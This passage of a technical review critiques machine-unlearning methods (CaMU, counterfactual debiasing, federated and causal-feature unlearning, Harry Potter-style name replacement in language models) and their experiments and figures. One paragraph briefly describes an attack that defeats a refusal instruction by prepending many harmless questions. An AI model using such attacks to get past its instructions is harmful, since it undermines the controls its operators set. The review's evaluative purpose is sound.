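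The paper judges CaMU more favourably because it scores each accuracy separately. On CIFAR-10, CaMU's accuracy is 81.64% on F and 82.19% on R, compared with 79.91% and 84.25% for the retrained model. Both figures are within about two points of the target, but the first is too high and the second too low, so the CaMU model is almost as accurate on the pictures it should have forgotten as on those it should have kept. Judging by accuracy alone, this looks like under-removal.

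Even a gap of the right size wouldn't prove success, because a method can widen the gap by making the model specifically bad at F. On Digit, T-S produces a gap more than four times that of the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, NGrad's larger gap came with a score on R nearly nine points lower than retraining's.

The reference model is also a problem, because Shen and colleagues trained the original CIFAR models for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and the retrained ones for 40. Retrain equivalence assumes the same training procedure for both, and longer training usually widens the gap, since the model fits R more closely. For the 15% deletion, retraining took about half as long as for the 10% and 20% deletions, which suggests fewer epochs. The retrained model's gap on CIFAR-10 was still 2.78 points, compared with 0.66 for CaMU. The extra training may therefore account for part of CaMU's shortfall,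 but probably not most of it.

### Whether the ablations support the graph

Shen and colleagues ran an *ablation*, which removes one component of a method to see what difference it makes. They compared full CaMU with three reduced versions. The first is plain fine-tuning on R. The second drops the counterfactual samples, which are noisy retained pictures with random labels. The third drops the "feature term", which keeps the features of retained pictures as they were in the original model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class or pictures.

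| | Fine-tuning on R | No counterfactual samples | No feature term | Full CaMU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class 0, Digit** | 84.73 | 76.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class 0, CIFAR-10** | 3.30 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Random 10%, CIFAR-10** | 83.76 | 79.12 | 76.02 | 81.64 | 79.91 |
| **Random 10%, CIFAR-100** | 61.16 | 62.26 | 58.89 | 60.92 | 55.40 |

The counterfactual samples make a large difference when the Digit classifier forgets a class. They matter much less on CIFAR-10, because fine-tuning alone reduces accuracy on the forgotten class to 3.30%. *CoUn* (2025) similarly found that every method it tried for class removal, including fine-tuning, came close to retraining.

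In random removal on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning nearly matches the full method, differing by 0.24 points on F, 0.20 on R and 0.09 on the test set. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning has the higher test accuracy, 88.45% against 87.32%. The benchmark *Deep Unlearn* (2024) lists fine-tuning among the most reliable of 18 methods, but these results still fit poorly with the causal account. Shen and colleagues introduced the counterfactual samples to disentangle F from R. Yet the samples have their largest effect on Digit, where a whole class is removed and there is little to disentangle, and very little effect on CIFAR-100, where the two sets overlap most.

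The wrong labels that the samples supply for F explain this pattern more simply. They push the classifier towards the retrained model's behaviour only when F is a whole class. When F is a random selection, training on R reinforces the correct labels for very similar pictures, which largely cancels the effect of the wrong ones. The ablation can't separate this explanation from the causal one, because it removes the noisy pictures and the wrong labels together. A version that kept the random labels and dropped the noisy pictures would have helped to separate them.

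The feature term copies the original model, so it may preserve some of the effect of F. On all four datasets, adding it raises accuracy on R and narrows the accuracy gap between R and F. On Fashion, the gap falls from 5.96 points to 1.55, compared with 3.41 for retraining. One can't tell from these figures whether the term preserves what the model learned specifically from F or improves the classifier overall.

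Shen and colleagues conclude that the ablations "substantiated the accuracy of the proposed causal graphs". I don't think ablations of this kind could do that, whatever their results.

 

An ablation changes the training loss and shows whether a term in it affects the result. To test the graph's account of how F and R influence the model and each other, one would change F or R instead. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) comes closer to such a test. It compares forget sets that are more or less entangled with R in the model's feature space, and finds that unlearning gets harder as entanglement increases. This supports the general idea that overlap makes unlearning harder, but not the graph's arrows between F and R.

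### Attacks, relearning and running time

Shen and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack and compared its success rate on each unlearned model with its rate on the retrained one. Across both tasks and all four datasets, CaMU's rates differ from the retrained models' by an average of 4.22 percentage points according to the table and 4.09 according to the text. (Using CaMU's CIFAR-100 class-removal rate from the ablation table, 71.25%, instead of the main table's 72.36% gives the text's figure.) With either figure, CaMU has the second-smallest average difference, after Unroll's 2.32 points.

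In random removal alone, CaMU's average difference from retraining is 3.34 points, fifth of the seven methods. SCRUB does better, at 1.82, although its CIFAR-10 classifier was right only about 27% of the time. An attack is a poor measure of privacy if it rates such an inaccurate classifier as closer to retraining than a working one. The class-removal rates are also hard to interpret because, as *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out, pictures of a deleted class differ from the other test pictures anyway, so an attacker can easily tell them apart.

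The appendix reports a much better average for CaMU on the additional tasks, 1.82 points, but positive and negative differences cancel in that figure. Averaging the absolute differences, as the main table does, gives 3.88 points.

In the relearning test, the experimenters fine-tuned each unlearned model on all of R and tracked the gap in accuracy between R and F. CaMU's gap was the most stable, which they interpret as a sign that no hidden knowledge of F remained. This is reasonable evidence for class removal, since residual knowledge of the class might well have brought its accuracy back up, but it is weak evidence for random removal. Fine-tuning the original model on R, with no other unlearning, leaves a gap of only 0.29 points on CIFAR-10, so a method that removed very little would also be expected to show a small, steady gap.

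CaMU is fast when F is small. It took about 1/18 as long as retraining to remove class 0 from CIFAR-10, and no other method was quicker. For a random 20% deletion, it took slightly less than 1/8 as long as retraining. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training pictures, the experimenters reused the forgotten pictures repeatedly, and CaMU took about 15 times as long as NGrad. The doubled number of retraining epochs exaggerates the speedup in every comparison with retraining.

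### Weak baselines

Some of the methods compared with CaMU performed so badly that beating them proves little. After the random 10% deletion, SCRUB's accuracy was 27.41% on R and 26.81% on F in CIFAR-10, and about 8% on both in CIFAR-100. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where gradient ascent was run until the whole classifier's accuracy fell to about 20%. It keeps this result in the comparison only as a warning that low accuracy on F can come from destroying the model.

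SCRUB can do far better. In Kurmanji and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, its test error was about 18%. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (2024) found that it had the best test and retain accuracy of the methods compared when a ResNet-18 had to forget a full class. But poor tuning may not fully explain the difference, because SCRUB has been fragile in other studies too. Hayes and colleagues filtered out failed runs before plotting its accuracy. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 3.5% when it had to remove 100 classes, compared with 74.9% for retraining.

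SISA retrains the affected shards without the deleted pictures, so its accuracy on F should be close to its accuracy on test pictures. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 55.66% on F, close to its 55.22% on R and well above its 37.92% on the test set. Shen and colleagues say that SISA fails to forget here, but SISA is an exact method and can't fail this way if run correctly. The most likely explanation is that the deleted pictures were still in the shards.

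### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have published a comparison that includes CaMU, and the later evidence comes from its own authors. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses CaMU as a baseline for a new method, SAFE, which handles deletion requests that arrive one after another. Its main experiment deletes 400 random pictures in each of 20 rounds.

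On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy on R and F was 2.58 points for CaMU and 5.83 for the retrained model, a better result for CaMU than in the original paper. CaMU did worse on TinyImagenet, a harder dataset. The retrained model scored 75.57% on R and 42.71% on F, a gap of almost 33 points. CaMU scored 38.60% and 36.17%, so its accuracy on R was about half the retrained model's, and its gap was only 2.43 points. SAFE kept more accuracy on R, at 49.64%, but its gap was even smaller, at 1.94 points.

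The same study also deleted pictures from a single class over successive rounds. This case falls between the original paper's two tasks, because R can still contain other pictures of the class. On Fashion, the retrained models averaged 71.38% accuracy on the deleted pictures, and CaMU averaged 25.41%. On test pictures of that class, the retrained models averaged 70.75% and CaMU 23.56%, while on the other classes CaMU was within two points of retraining. CaMU had therefore over-removed, erasing much of what the model would have learned about the class from the retained pictures. The random labels are probably the reason, because when all the forgotten pictures belong to one class, every wrong label trains the model away from the same correct answer.

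## Shared concepts and backgrounds as confounders in image models

CaMU's arrows between F and R match nothing that happens in training, and a common cause behind both sets would describe their link better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples*, look for such common causes in the way pictures come about. Their paper appeared in April 2024, three months after CaMU. Its subject is bias: deleting data can leave a skewed training set, and the usual ways of forgetting can confuse a classifier about the pictures it keeps. (Later work on language models makes a related argument about knowledge in text.)

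### How a picture of a rabbit comes about

The graph that Chen and colleagues draw describes how the world produces pictures, not how pictures train a network. It has these variables:

- Z_i, the *causal factors* of class i, are the features that make an animal a rabbit rather than a mouse.
- V, the *background variables*, cover the surroundings and the style of the picture.
- B, the *domain variable*, influences both the background and the causal factors.
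- U, the *class-level concepts*, are broader groups such as "rodent", which covers rabbits, mice and squirrels. (Rabbits aren't rodents, but CIFAR-100 files all three under "small mammals", which serves as well.)
- X is the picture, Y_i its class, and Ŷ_i the model's prediction.

The rules that connect them are

```
Z_i  =  f_i(concept of class i, B)
X    =  g(Z_i, factors of related classes, V)
Y_i  =  l(Z_i)
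```

The factors of related classes help produce the image because some rabbits look a lot like mice. The true class depends only on Z_i, so a good classifier should respond to the rabbit and not to other things that tend to appear with it.

### How deletion skews what remains

Two back-door paths lead from the causal factors to the prediction. *Shortcut bias* follows the path

```
Z_i  ←  B  →  V  →  X  →  Ŷ_i
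```

In the paper's example, a data set shows rabbits against many backgrounds, and after some deletions most of the remaining rabbits sit on grass. The model may then use grass as a sign of rabbits and do badly on a rabbit in the snow. *Label bias* follows the path

```
Z_i  ←  concept  →  Z_j  →  X  →  Ŷ_i
```

Here the data start with equal numbers of rabbits, mice and squirrels. If most deletion requests concern squirrels, the model will tend to mistake squirrels for rabbits or mice, which are now more common in the data.

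Both effects are real, but the back-door paths don't explain them. The graph describes the data before any deletion, when both examples were balanced, and has no variable for deletion. Grass becomes associated with rabbits because deletion removed the rabbits on other backgrounds. Whether a picture is kept depends on both the animal and the background, so being kept is a collider, like the student's grades in Hu and colleagues' example. R contains only the pictures that were kept, and the resulting bias is usually called selection bias rather than confounding. Label bias has a simpler explanation, because a classifier that has seen few squirrels will predict "squirrel" less often, whether or not squirrels share a concept with mice. The shared concept explains only which label squirrels get instead.

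Averaging over backgrounds can correct for selection as well as confounding, but only if the weights come from the original data, because the background proportions in R are skewed.

### Where the forgotten rabbits should go

Chen and colleagues trace a third problem, *algorithmic bias*, to the unlearning method itself. Many methods train the model to mislabel forgotten pictures, and CaMU picks the wrong label at random. A model trained to label rabbits as eagles has to rely on whatever pictures of the two happen to share, which can damage its recognition of the retained animals. Labeling rabbits as mice is easier because the model only has to ignore what sets rabbits apart. Chen and colleagues say that the label "eagle" creates a new confounder between the two classes, but this uses the term loosely, since the wrong label links rabbits and eagles in the network's parameters without becoming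 a common cause of them.

Comparison with retrained models supports the practical advice for whole classes. When Chen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-100 classifier without rabbits, it labelled about 82% of rabbit images as hamsters (37%), mice (26%) or squirrels (19%).

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, independently found the same pattern. They fitted a simple rule that recognises trucks from a model's score for "truck", then applied it to automobiles. For a model retrained without automobiles, the rule classified 90% of automobiles as trucks. The figure was 35% after unlearning with random labels and 10% after SCRUB. An attacker could use this difference to detect that the model had been trained on automobiles.

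Their own remedy sets the original model's probability for the forgotten class to zero, shifts the remaining probability towards similar classes, and trains the model to output the result. It needs no causal graph. With this method, the rule accepted 84% of automobiles. Using a single similarity score for each pair of classes matched retraining better than using separate scores for each picture. This is some reason to doubt that Chen and colleagues' method needs to make an edited version of every forgotten picture.

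Moving forgotten pictures into neighbouring classes can change accuracy on the retained classes. In an extreme case, *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a face classifier from which young women were unlearned using a method that reassigns their share of the predictions to the other groups. Accuracy rose by 70 percentage points for older women and fell by 14 points for young men.

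A related label is also the wrong target when R still contains rabbits, for the same reason that CaMU's random labels are. Chen and colleagues nevertheless use the same loss when they delete a random 20% or 40% of the data.

### From the formula to an altered picture

To remove the two data biases, Chen and colleagues replace the ordinary prediction with a prediction under an intervention on the causal factors. Writing z′ for the factors of related classes, their formula is

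```
P(Ŷ | do(Z_i), B, U)  =  Σ_v P(v | B) · Σ_z′ P(Ŷ | Z_i, v, z′) · P(z′ | U)
```

The method keeps the rabbit fixed, computes the prediction for each background and each set of related features, and averages the results. A real back-door adjustment would also average over domains and concepts, but the left side of the equation still holds B and U fixed. In the paper's graph, fixing the domain and the concept already blocks both back-door paths, so the prediction under do(Z_i) equals the ordinary prediction given Z_i, B and U.

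The implementation is closer to a real adjustment than the formula is, at least for backgrounds. Chen and colleagues assume all backgrounds are equally likely, so the weights don't depend on R, and average over a random sample of them. This is a sensible way to address selection bias, but the skew will return if the sampled backgrounds come from R. For related animals, they sample only within the same concept.

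Computing a prediction for every combination would take too long, so they average the backgrounds first and make one prediction:

```
P(Ŷ | do(Z_i), B, U)  ≈  P(Ŷ | z_i + average background + 0.2 · average related factors)
```

The network therefore receives a composite of the rabbit, a blur of many backgrounds, and a faint overlay of other small mammals. If the network's scores were roughly linear in its inputs, its prediction on this composite could be close to the average of the separate predictions. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because a rabbit on a blur may look like nothing in the training data.

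To separate the rabbit from the background, the method computes the gradient at each pixel, which measures how strongly the original model's loss responds to that pixel. It treats the half of the pixels with the lowest values as background and the other half as causal factors. If the rabbit fills a tenth of the picture, the method wrongly treats at least 40% of the picture as rabbit. A more basic problem is that the gradients show what the model relies on, which may not be the rabbit. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the gradients of robust models outline objects well, but a model that identifies rabbits by the grass will have large gradients on the grass.

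In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that a network trained on heavily biased pictures can learn a class largely as its background. In one of their data sets, 99.5% of the training pictures show birds against the usual background for their type, such as water for waterbirds. When they used gradient ascent to make a network forget a class, the network lost much of its information about the background, and its accuracy on birds of that class in unusual places rose. A mask based on the network's gradients would probably mark the background as causal.

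### Counterfactual pictures and the contrastive loss

For each forgotten picture, Chen and colleagues construct a *counterfactual example*, a minimally altered version that the original model assigns to another class. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, they replace parts of the animal with matching parts from pictures of related animals until the prediction changes to another class, such as "mouse". For tables of personal data, they use a generative model to search for a similar record with a different prediction.

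This is a counterfactual about the input (what if the animal had looked slightly different?), whereas unlearning involves a counterfactual about the training data. The two give the same answer fairly often. In the retraining test, the retrained model gave 73% of the rabbits the same label that their counterfactual examples had received. This agreement is an empirical regularity that the graph does not imply.

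The full training loss has four parts. The first trains the new model to agree with the original on retained pictures, using the composites. The second trains the new model to treat a forgotten rabbit as the original model treats its edited version. The third is a *contrastive loss*, which pulls the features of the forgotten rabbit towards those of its edited version and away from those of retained pictures of other classes. The fourth is the ordinary training loss on R.

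The contrastive loss partly counteracts the second part. Its "other classes" cover every retained picture that the original model didn't label as a rabbit, including those of real mice. The forgotten rabbit picture therefore moves towards an edited picture that counts as a mouse and away from pictures of real mice. Chen and colleagues argue that this loss hardly affects R, because its gradient on a retained picture is small when the picture's features differ from the rabbit's. By the same reasoning, the gradient is largest for the related animals that the method is supposed to protect.

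| Step | Basis | Does any experiment vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over backgrounds and related factors | Causal theory, given the graph | No |
| Averaging before predicting | Approximation | No |
| Counting half of the features as background | Heuristic | No |
| Weight of 0.2 for related factors | Chosen by hand | No |
| Training towards the counterfactual example | Pattern in retrained models | Yes, by dropping that loss |
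| Contrastive loss | Heuristic | Yes, by dropping it |

The ablation always keeps the loss that contains the do-step for R, and it uses uniform deletion, where neither data bias should arise. It therefore can't show whether the causal part of the method helps.

One of its results is also hard to explain. After a 10% deletion, accuracy on R was 73% with both forgetting losses removed, compared with 90% for the full method. Without those losses, the model is trained only to be correct on R and agree with the original model there, so accuracy on R should be easier to preserve. Perhaps training on the composites lowers accuracy and the forgetting losses offset this, but testing that would require a version trained on unaltered pictures.

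### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues claim to beat SCRUB by 3% on R and 13% on F when a ResNet-18 forgets 20 whole classes of CIFAR-100. These appear to be relative differences. Their table shows their method at 76.8% accuracy on R, against 74.9% for SCRUB, and at 5.6% on F, against 6.3%. Lower is better on F, so the gains are 1.9 and 0.7 percentage points. The gain on R could be noise, because both methods have a standard deviation of 2.3 points there, and it shrinks to 0.4 points with the larger ResNet-34.

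Chen and colleagues attribute SCRUB's weaker result to random labels, but SCRUB doesn't assign labels. The SISA baseline is again puzzling because its accuracy on the 20 forgotten classes is 5.6% rather than zero.

The effects are much larger when deletion is uneven. After 60% of the rabbit images were deleted, SCRUB misclassified 72% of the remaining ones, and the new method misclassified 33%. The new method leaves the model substantially more useful, but this doesn't show that it unlearns well. The original model was trained on all the rabbit images, so a method that forgot very little would also do well on the remaining ones. Determining whether the lower error rate comes from less bias or from incomplete forgetting would require measuring forgetting on the deleted images in the same experiment.

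Chen and colleagues test shortcut bias only on tables of personal data, with sex in the role of the background, so no experiment covers the example of rabbits on grass. On Adult, a data set for predicting high salaries, they assume that 30% of the women ask for their data to be deleted. They measure *disparate impact*, the rate of favourable predictions for women divided by the rate for men. A value of 1 means the rates are equal.

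| | Disparate impact, Adult | Disparate impact, German credit data | Accuracy on R, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0.93 | 0.95 | 82% |
| **Retrained "without bias"** | 0.89 | 0.91 | 76% |
| **Chen and colleagues** | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74% |
| **SCRUB** | 0.76 | 0.82 | 72% |

The method comes closer to the reference than SCRUB on both data sets. However, Chen and colleagues chose sex as a background variable by hand, and the do-step averages it out. Averaging out an applicant's sex might well make predictions more equal even without deleting any data. Applying the same step to SCRUB or to the original model would have shown how much of the gain comes from unlearning.

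Fairer predictions don't prove that the shortcut is gone, either. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) points out that a model's outputs can be robust while the link between label and attribute is still encoded and can be restored.

### When retraining inherits the bias

Matching a retrained model can conflict with reducing reliance on backgrounds. If deletion leaves mostly rabbits on grass, a model retrained on R will learn to rely on grass. Under retrain equivalence this is the correct result, so an unlearned model fails if it recognises rabbits in the snow much better than the retrained model does. This conflict does not appear in the experiments because Chen and colleagues retrained their reference model "without bias", which makes it a different standard from retrain equivalence.

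In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) deleted half the pictures of African Americans aged 20 to 29 from FairFace, a collection of face pictures, and retrained a classifier that predicts age. Its accuracy on new pictures of that group fell from 71.2% to 58.7%. They then retrained again, sampling the group's remaining pictures more often so that each group had its original share of the training data, and accuracy recovered to 69.6%. They use this reweighted retraining as their reference and state that their objective differs from that of ordinary unlearning.

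Reweighted retraining also intervenes on the training data, but it replaces them with R weighted to the original group proportions. It uses none of the forgotten pictures, only the number of pictures in F from each group. Using even these counts violates the strict definition of exact unlearning. For most purposes this seems justified, because it avoids a much worse classifier for the people who remain in the group.

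Reweighting can't replace information that only F contained. On a small dataset of bird images, it recovered less than a third of the accuracy the affected group had lost. De Min and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the few remaining images.

Chen and colleagues' method meets the debiased standard less clearly than reweighting does because, like CaMU, it makes the new model copy the original on R. If the new model still recognises rabbits in the snow, it may have kept part of the effect of F, even though the method is described as debiasing.

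Uneven deletion also causes problems other than unfairness. *FaLW* (2026) reports that when the forget set from CIFAR-100 is unbalanced, approximate methods forget some examples too thoroughly and others too little. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) objects that even retraining can leave a forgotten example's influence in place when similar examples remain. Under retrain equivalence, however, what the model learns from those similar examples is an effect of R and should stay.

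### Freezing the "causal" features

A more recent method relies even more heavily on the split between causal factors and backgrounds. In *federated learning*, many clients, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. Each client sends updates to a server, which combines them. In *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation*, Nguyen, Hansaja and colleagues (2026) aim to remove particular clients' contributions after training.

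Nguyen and colleagues use a causal graph with two kinds of factors. Causal factors influence both the picture and its label and are the same in every domain, while non-causal factors influence only the picture and differ between domains. They conclude that unlearning should erase only domain-specific information, because changing the causal features would harm the retained clients.

The model has to be trained for this from the start. It has two encoders, parts of the network that compute features, one for causal factors and one for non-causal factors. The causal encoder learns to give pictures of the same class similar features, and the non-causal encoder learns to give them varied ones. A classifier predicts the label from the causal features, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from both kinds. To unlearn clients, the server freezes the causal encoder and updates the non-causal encoder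 in a direction that agrees with the retained clients' gradients and conflicts with those of the forgotten clients.

The derivation assumes that causal and non-causal factors are independent. Chen and colleagues assume they are dependent, because the domain influences both in their graph, and this dependence is their only reason for the adjustment. Real pictures often show such dependence. Camels, for example, appear mostly in deserts.

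Even if the factors are independent, the forgotten clients helped to train the causal encoder, and freezing it preserves whatever they contributed. That would be harmless if the retained clients alone would have produced the same encoder, but this is an untested assumption of the method. In the paper's equations, the classifier uses only the causal features, so changing the non-causal encoder can't alter any prediction. But the reported accuracies do change during unlearning, so the model in the experiments must differ from the one in the equations.

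For the main test, Nguyen and colleagues used PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They divided these among 20 clients, five for each style, and removed all the clients of one style. Accuracy on the forgotten clients' data was 70.97%, very close to the 70.51% after retraining. On the retained clients' data it was 92.33%, compared with 82.84% after retraining. (The paper's table gives this difference as 14.49 points, but it is 9.49.)

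Nguyen and colleagues count the higher accuracy as an advantage, and it is one for users. But it also puts the unlearned model far from the reference, which weakens the evidence of unlearning. The gap probably arises because the two models learned in different ways, so a fairer reference would use the same two-encoder training on the retained clients alone. However the accuracy is interpreted, each round of unlearning transmits 16 megabytes instead of the 43 needed for retraining, because only part of the model changes.

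Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their causal features are independent of the domain, using coloured digits whose colour is correlated with the label. The features differed very little between domains. But a model trained where colour and label had a strong positive correlation was 89.5% accurate in that domain and 73.2% accurate where the correlation was reversed. Features that ignored colour completely should not have produced such a drop, unless the domains differed in some other way.

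Kwon and colleagues, who observed at the outset that such information can rarely be separated cleanly, also divide their forget set into "causal" and "bias" examples. They sort the examples by how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, and find that the causal group still contains pictures with the usual background. Their method worked best when they allowed more of these pictures into the causal group instead of making it as pure as possible.

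## Knowledge as a confounder in language models

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats knowledge about a person as a confounder, as Chen and colleagues had done with the background of a picture three months earlier. Suppose a language model has to forget Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, given only his Wikipedia page. The page also mentions other things, such as the town of Rantzau in Holstein, and the model should keep what it knows about those. Liu and colleagues call this task *targeted unlearning*.

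Retrain equivalence doesn't quite fit the task, because a model retrained without the page would also lose whatever the page had taught it about Rantzau. A better reference would be a model trained on the same page with only the facts about Wattenbach removed.

### Replacing Harry with Jon

The causal analysis reinterprets an older method from *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make Llama2-7b, a language model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Gradient ascent would penalise every correct prediction in the novels, but most of them have nothing to do with Harry Potter. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mainly teaches the model to forget what "my name is" means.

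Eldan and Russinovich instead asked what a model never trained on the novels would predict next at each point in the text. To estimate this, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the text with these substitutions, then trained it to make the same predictions on the unaltered text. After "Harry Potter studies", the model should then continue as it would for any schoolboy, perhaps with "art" rather than "magic". They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, and lowered the score of any token to which the copy gave a higher score than the original model did.

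The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. Some knowledge survived, since the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools and could still supply the wizards' insult "Mudblood". *The Boy Who Survived*, a 2024 reply, argues that the removal is harder than reported.

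Name replacement also made the trained model inconsistent. A sentence in which Harry introduces himself became a training example in which Harry says his name is Jon, and the model made the same kind of switch. Eldan and Russinovich reduced the problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the probability of substitutes that had already appeared.

### A common cause of prompt and continuation

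Liu and colleagues wanted to know what this procedure approximates. Their causal graph has three variables.

```
            E   facts about Wattenbach
          ┌─┴─┐
          ▼   ▼
 prompt   X ─► Y   continuation
```

Here E stands for knowledge, rather than the features of a picture as in CaMU. To keep the example small, let E consist of a birth year and a birthplace. Its actual value is e₀ = (1819, Rantzau). The derivation also includes hypothetical worlds in which Wattenbach is a different person, with a value such as (1923, New York). E affects the prompt, because a sentence about him may mention his birth year, and it affects the continuation, which may name his birthplace. It is therefore a confounder of X and Y.

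Liu and colleagues state two assumptions behind the graph. The first is that the arrows point the right way. In the sentence "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", the name comes last and probably determines which country the sentence begins with, so the arrow should run from Y to X. Sentences on Wikipedia mostly begin with their subject, and Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting other documents in that style. The second assumption is that knowledge about everyone and everything else stays fixed at its actual value. Otherwise, other facts could link X and Y, and adjusting for E alone would not be enough.

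Given these assumptions, back-door adjustment yields the prediction that depends on the prompt without depending on the true facts about Wattenbach:

```
p(Y | do(X = x))  =  Σ_e  p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)
```

The original model learned from the actual world, so it supplies only the term with E = e₀. Liu and colleagues estimate the other terms by letting other people stand in for Wattenbach:

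1. Replace the name, so that "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" becomes "Paul Marston was born in 1819 in the town of".
2. Put an instruction before the text telling the model to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record its probabilities for the next token.
3. Change the name back, by moving any probability that the model gives to Marston's name to Wattenbach's.
4. Repeat this for other stand-ins, 20 in the main experiments, and average the probabilities with equal weights.
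5. Train a copy of the original model to give the averaged probabilities when it reads the unaltered prompt.

Suppose the original model continues the sentence about Wattenbach with "Rantzau" 90% of the time. For three stand-ins, it gives Berlin 40%, London 50% and Stockholm 60%, respectively. If each city gets no probability from the other two stand-ins, averaging over the three gives Berlin about 13%, London 17% and Stockholm 20%. No town stands out in the average, and Rantzau has almost no probability.

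### How much of this is deconfounding

The formula is correct for the graph, but confounding contributes little to the result. The prediction changes because the formula averages over many values of E instead of using one. The same average would be needed if E affected only the continuation and were not a confounder. The arrow from E to X matters only for the weights in that average. If the prompt were ordinary evidence, the year 1819 would make some people more likely than others, and the weights would be p(e | x). Under do(X = x), somebody has written "1819" into the prompt from outside, so it carries no information about the person and the weights are p(e).

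Unlearning probably shouldn't discard this evidence. A model never trained on text about Wattenbach would still sensibly guess a German town from the German name and the year. In the imagined population, that guess is the ordinary conditional prediction p(Y | X = x), so the retrained model should resemble the unadjusted distribution more closely than the adjusted one.

In practice, the method moves back towards ordinary conditioning. The derivation assumes that the stand-ins are real people about whom the model has learned facts, but Liu and colleagues found that obscure names worked better, and they used random names generated by GPT-4, such as Elsa Nordström and Theopompus Philotheou. The model presumably has no information about these people and has to predict from the rest of the prompt, including the year. The average then describes the model's output for an unfamiliar person. This is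 a reasonable target, since Wattenbach is supposed to become unfamiliar to the model, but one could have proposed it without the graph.

### What the derivation adds to the method

The derivation did lead to three changes in the original procedure, and Liu and colleagues tested each of them.

Averaging follows from the sum in the formula, whereas the original method used only one term of that sum. To test averaging, they did 30 runs for each number of stand-ins. With more stand-ins, the model invented fewer answers and fewer runs had unusually bad results. Their explanation is that averaging flattens the probabilities until replies such as "I don't know" can emerge. The model was trained only on encyclopedia text, yet it also behaved this way when answering questions.

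Changing the name back follows from the meaning of E = e, which gives the same person different facts. Without this step, a model trained with Donald Trump as the stand-in for Dany Robin answered a question about her birth name with Trump's. This test used famous stand-ins to make the difference easier to see, so the step may matter less with the obscure names in the main experiments. Changing the name back also replaces the original method's two patches with a single rule.

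The added instruction helps estimate one of the formula's terms when the text contains facts that conflict with the new name, but it is not part of the formula. With the instruction, the model made up less information and resisted attacks better.

These are useful improvements, and the formula explains the first two well. But the fact that E is a confounder matters only for the weights, and none of the ablations varies them. An ablation could have compared equal weights with weights that favour stand-ins who fit the prompt.

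### Results on real people

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), a benchmark of 100 little-known real people. It has 476 questions about them, 1,826 about things linked from their pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 about unrelated celebrities. GPT-4 graded many of the answers. The table gives three of its scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "Privacy" means not revealing the facts, "quality" means fluent and relevant answers, whether or not they are true, and the last column is the share of answers in which the model indicated it had no information.

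| | Privacy | Quality | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient ascent** | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| **NPO** | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| **Instruction not to answer, no training** | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| **Original name replacement** | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| **New method, one stand-in** | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| **New method, 20 stand-ins** | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Most of the gain in privacy and in admitted ignorance comes with the single stand-in version, before any averaging. Averaging mostly improves the quality of the answers here, although Liu and colleagues report that it reduced inventions more clearly when the model had to forget only two people. (Their text puts the rate of "no information" answers above 90%, which may refer to another setting or to a score scaled by the best method's.)

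The original method may be better than this comparison suggests, because Liu and colleagues had to reimplement it and left out its second component, the copy of the model trained further on the books. In Eldan and Russinovich's ablation, name replacement alone could match the forgetting of the full method, but doing so lowered HellaSwag accuracy to 0.54.

Instructing the model not to answer has competitive scores in the table, but it made the model refuse many unrelated questions and was easy to circumvent. One attack puts up to 100 normally answered questions about other people before the target question. The attack cut the instruction's forgetting score from 83 to 5 out of 100, while the score of the method with 20 stand-ins stayed at about 86.

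### The retrained model and invented facts

WPU has no retrained model, because the facts come from pretraining, which is far too expensive to repeat. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, avoids this problem because the model learns about the authors through fine-tuning, which can be repeated with some of them left out. The main score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with the retrained model's. A value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between them.

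When the models had to forget 10% of the authors, both versions of the new method scored best, and most of the other methods, including the original name replacement, did not exceed a p-value of 0.05. With 5% of the authors, NPO came closer to the retrained model but erased more of the knowledge that was meant to be kept. Liu and colleagues reported each method at the training epoch with its best p-value, which nobody could identify in practice without a retrained model for comparison. They also added a rule for training on the words inside book titles, which the original method lacked, so the causal additions may not account for the whole gain.

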